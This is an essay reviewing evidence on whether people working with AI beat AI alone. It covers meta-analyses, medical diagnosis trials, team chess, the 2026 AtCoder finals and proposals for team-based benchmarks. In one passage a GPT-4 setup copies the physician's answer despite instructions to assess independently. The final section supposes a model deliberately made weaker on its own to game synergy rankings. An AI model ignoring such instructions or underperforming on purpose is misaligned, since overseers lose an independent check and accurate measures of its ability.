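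Luck could explain part of the shortfall, because the better of two scores is usually a little too high. If the person and the machine were equally good and each average came from 50 observations, the higher average would be about 0.08 standard deviations too high. But this effect shrinks when one partner is clearly ahead, and those are the cases where pairs did worst. Pairs scored 0.54 standard deviations below the machine when the machine was the stronger partner, and 0.46 above the person when the person was stronger.

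The type of task also mattered. Pairs scored 0.27 below the better partner alone on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above on creation tasks, such as writing or making images. The creation figure comes from only 34 of the 370 results, and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and a machine filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

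These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers. The results were similar: pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval overlaps the earlier one, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown. The agents may have made mistakes that went unnoticed, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for AI alone, so for more than 90% of them we can't tell whether the person added anything.

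Pairs of people and AI did better in these newer studies when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and tasks that divide well may be easier in other ways.

In a newer example of a creation task, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care in simulated intensive care cases. Raters scored texts that a chatbot drafted and a physician revised higher than texts written by either alone. On five-point scales, the revised texts scored 1.1 points higher than the physicians' own texts for empathy but only 0.3 points higher for medical validity.

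### When overriding the machine helps

In most of these experiments, a person sees the machine's answer and decides whether to keep it. The person can then raise the score only by replacing wrong answers with right ones, and lowers it by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *r* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The pair's accuracy is

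*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

This is higher than *a* only if

*r*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 cases right. A doctor reviewing its answers corrects half of the 10 wrong ones but also makes 10% of the right ones wrong. That makes 5 corrections and 9 new errors, so the pair gets 86 right. The doctor was five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. To improve on the machine alone, that ratio would have to exceed nine, because the machine gave nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

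The same person can therefore help a weak machine and harm a strong one. This table assumes someone who always corrects half of the machine's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers:

| Machine alone | *r*/*s* needed to help | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | above 1.5 | 77.0% |
| 75% | above 3 | 83.8% |
| 90% | above 9 | 90.5% |
| 99% | above 99 | 94.6% |

Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe fit this pattern. Both used the same design, and the machine was 73% accurate in each. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the machine, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 pictures. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the machine, so they changed more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to people who are good at a task also being better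 at judging when to trust the machine.

A person who is weaker than the machine overall can still help it, but only if they know where it fails. An amateur who knows the ring trick could stop a superhuman Go program from losing to it, just as Meehl's clinician could correct a formula that didn't account for a broken leg.

Few experiments let people learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers given afterwards. When people got explanations from the AI but never learned who had been right, pairs scored 0.31 below the better partner. When they got both explanations and correct answers, pairs scored 0.30 above the better partner, although that estimate rests on 24 results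 and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so the difference may have another cause, but it is still a good reason not to treat the average shortfall as a fixed fact about people.

### Doctors who kept the wrong diagnosis

The clearest recent medical evidence comes from kidney disease. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. An answer counted as correct if the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one.

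| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 37.2% |
| Doctors with GPT-5's suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

GPT-5 was a benchmark on the same cases, not a randomised group, so the trial didn't quite have three arms. There were only ten cases, so the size of the gap could be quite different with another ten. But the doctors with AI scored about 20 points below the model, and someone who had copied its suggestions would have scored about 77%.

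The doctors in the AI group gave their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, so it is possible to see what went wrong. In 178 responses, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. A doctor dropped a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion only once. The doctors therefore made far more errors by keeping their own wrong answers than by trusting wrong suggestions.

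This is understandable, because a doctor who doesn't know how accurate GPT-5 is on such cases has to judge its suggestion by their own reasoning, which had just led to the wrong diagnosis in these 178 responses.

Doctors randomised to receive AI suggestions scored 57.5%, compared with 37.2% for those without AI, and this 20-point difference is the fair estimate of the benefit. The AI group scored only 25.4% before seeing the suggestions, so the rise within that group overstates the benefit. Its doctors may have put less effort into their first answer because they knew that a suggestion was coming.

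An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no benefit from giving physicians GPT-4. The researchers gave 50 physicians six cases and scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those with only conventional resources, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers had refined the model's prompt beforehand, whereas the physicians wrote their own. Poor prompting could therefore explain the gap, and so could physicians dismissing good suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial didn't test either explanation.

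Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how physicians and AI work together. They built a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and commented on where the two differed. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% without it. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the abstract, and the physicians with AI did not score significantly lower. A better procedure can apparently close most of the gap between physicians and the AI, but the trial gives no sign that they did better together than the AI did alone.

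When the physician answered first, the AI's "independent" assessment appeared from the transcripts to borrow from the physician's answer, despite instructions not to. This was a fault in the procedure because an AI that repeats the physician's mistakes is less likely to catch them.

All three studies used written cases in which someone had already collected the relevant facts, so the gains may not carry over to real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, found treatment failure in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model and in 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial didn't test the model alone, which would have been unsafe without first knowing much more about how it handles real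 patients.

### Team chess

People who expect human-AI teams to stay ahead have often pointed to chess. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament was open to people, programs and any combination of the two. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with machines could matter more than chess skill or computing power.

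By 2014 the advantage was much less clear. In a freestyle event that year, teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly. If each of the 95 wins were equally likely to go to either side, a split at least this uneven would happen about 30% of the time. The totals also don't show how many games each side played or how strong its opponents were.

Programs have become much stronger since then. A grandmaster who would expect to score about one point in 100 games against Stockfish can seldom tell which of its moves are mistakes, so the override formula implies that almost any interference would do harm. Teams probably lost their advantage in the second half of the 2010s. The date is uncertain because freestyle tournaments didn't test the same program on the same hardware with and without a human partner. The 2005 winners also used several computers, which might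 partly explain their result.

Correspondence chess allows players to use programs and gives them days to think, which may leave a person more chance to contribute. Nearly all games between its top players now end in draws, so the results wouldn't show whether a person was still improving the machine's moves slightly.

### The claim about AtCoder

After OpenAI's system won both divisions of the 2026 AtCoder finals, some commentators concluded that people with AI now lose to AI alone, and even that adding a person now makes the result worse. Their evidence is that finalists in the heuristic division lost even though they could use language models to write their code, so typing speed wasn't holding them back.

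That would support the first claim only in a limited sense. The commentators themselves said the finalists could use AI to write code but not for ideas. AtCoder's (2025) general rules for these contests, published the previous June, were looser and let contestants ask AI for ideas too. But they banned scripts that generate many programs and keep the best, while OpenAI's entry came with software built to use extra computing power during the contest. The finalists probably also had weaker models, since Borys Minaiev of OpenAI compared the entry's model to GPT-5.6, which The Decoder reports was due for release that week.

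The finals therefore compared a strong AI system with people who had restricted access to other models. They show that a champion's ideas couldn't make up for those disadvantages within two days. To show that the champion's contribution was negative, the organisers would have had to give some finalists OpenAI's full system and find that they scored lower than the system did alone. Those finalists might not have scored lower, since people working with Opus 4.8 in the AppSci-Bench tests did about as well as the model alone.

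### What a cheap verifier does for the person

The ban on automatic selection shows how useful a contest's scoring program is. AtCoder said it was worried that such methods are extremely strong in short contests and would let contestants get better results by using more computing power.

A person can improve on a model's work much more when the answers are easy to check. Suppose that a model writes 100 programs, 90 of which work, and that reliable tests identify the 10 failures. A programmer can leave the 90 alone, so *s* falls to zero and every repair raises the total. If the programmer repairs half of the failures, 95 programs work. The doctors in the kidney trial had no quick test to confirm that GPT-5 was right.

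But the same tests make the programmer easier to replace. A short script can send each failure back to the model. If every retry has a 30% chance of success, two rounds leave about five of the ten failures (10 × 0.7²), the same number the programmer left, and more rounds would leave fewer. The person is then useful only for problems the model fails repeatedly, or for noticing that the tests check the wrong thing.

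AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some chat services now run this loop after a single ordinary request, improving a program, testing it and improving it again, and that users can't easily tell when this happens. AtCoder plans to ban generative AI from its short heuristic contests, apart from code completion, and is considering separate human-only and with-AI divisions for the long ones. If it also entered an AI system alone, each long contest would provide scores for people alone, AI alone and people using AI. Contestants would choose their own division, though, so the better programmers might gather in one of them.

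### Whether to test teams or machines

Some researchers think that the field should test teams of people and AI much more often. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue more broadly that benchmarks steer development, so a field that mostly tests whether AI can do a task instead of a person will build AI that replaces people. They add that such tests give no credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a user learn. They also cite Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict when it will fail.

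Their proposed first benchmark would use real software problems and four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, and two ways of working together. It would record how often people were right to accept or override the AI. It would also test people's unaided skill before and after, which could reveal cases where a team did well but the person learned nothing.

The obvious objection is that testing people with a model takes much more time and effort than testing the model alone. A developer can test a new model alone overnight, while the kidney trial needed 97 doctors, and its result applies to a model that several others have since overtaken. Kulveit and colleagues answer that developers could do quick checks with simulated users and save real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated users probably understate people's biases and tiredness, which matters a great deal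 when testing whether a person will override a correct answer.

There are also good reasons to keep testing AI alone. Many systems will work unsupervised, and a team's score doesn't measure how they would perform that way. The score also depends on how skilled the team's human members are with AI, so a poor result may be weak evidence about the model. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They don't want to abandon tests of AI alone, which they say answer a different question, and they consider such tests essential for self-driving cars, for example.

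The weaker part of their argument is that team scores would steer developers towards AI that complements people. In the 2026 pooled results, people gained most when the AI was the stronger partner, so a developer could rank high on team scores by building a model that works well with little help from its user. If systems were ranked by synergy instead, a developer could raise a model's rank by making it perform worse on its own. Publishing all three scores for each system would reveal both tactics.
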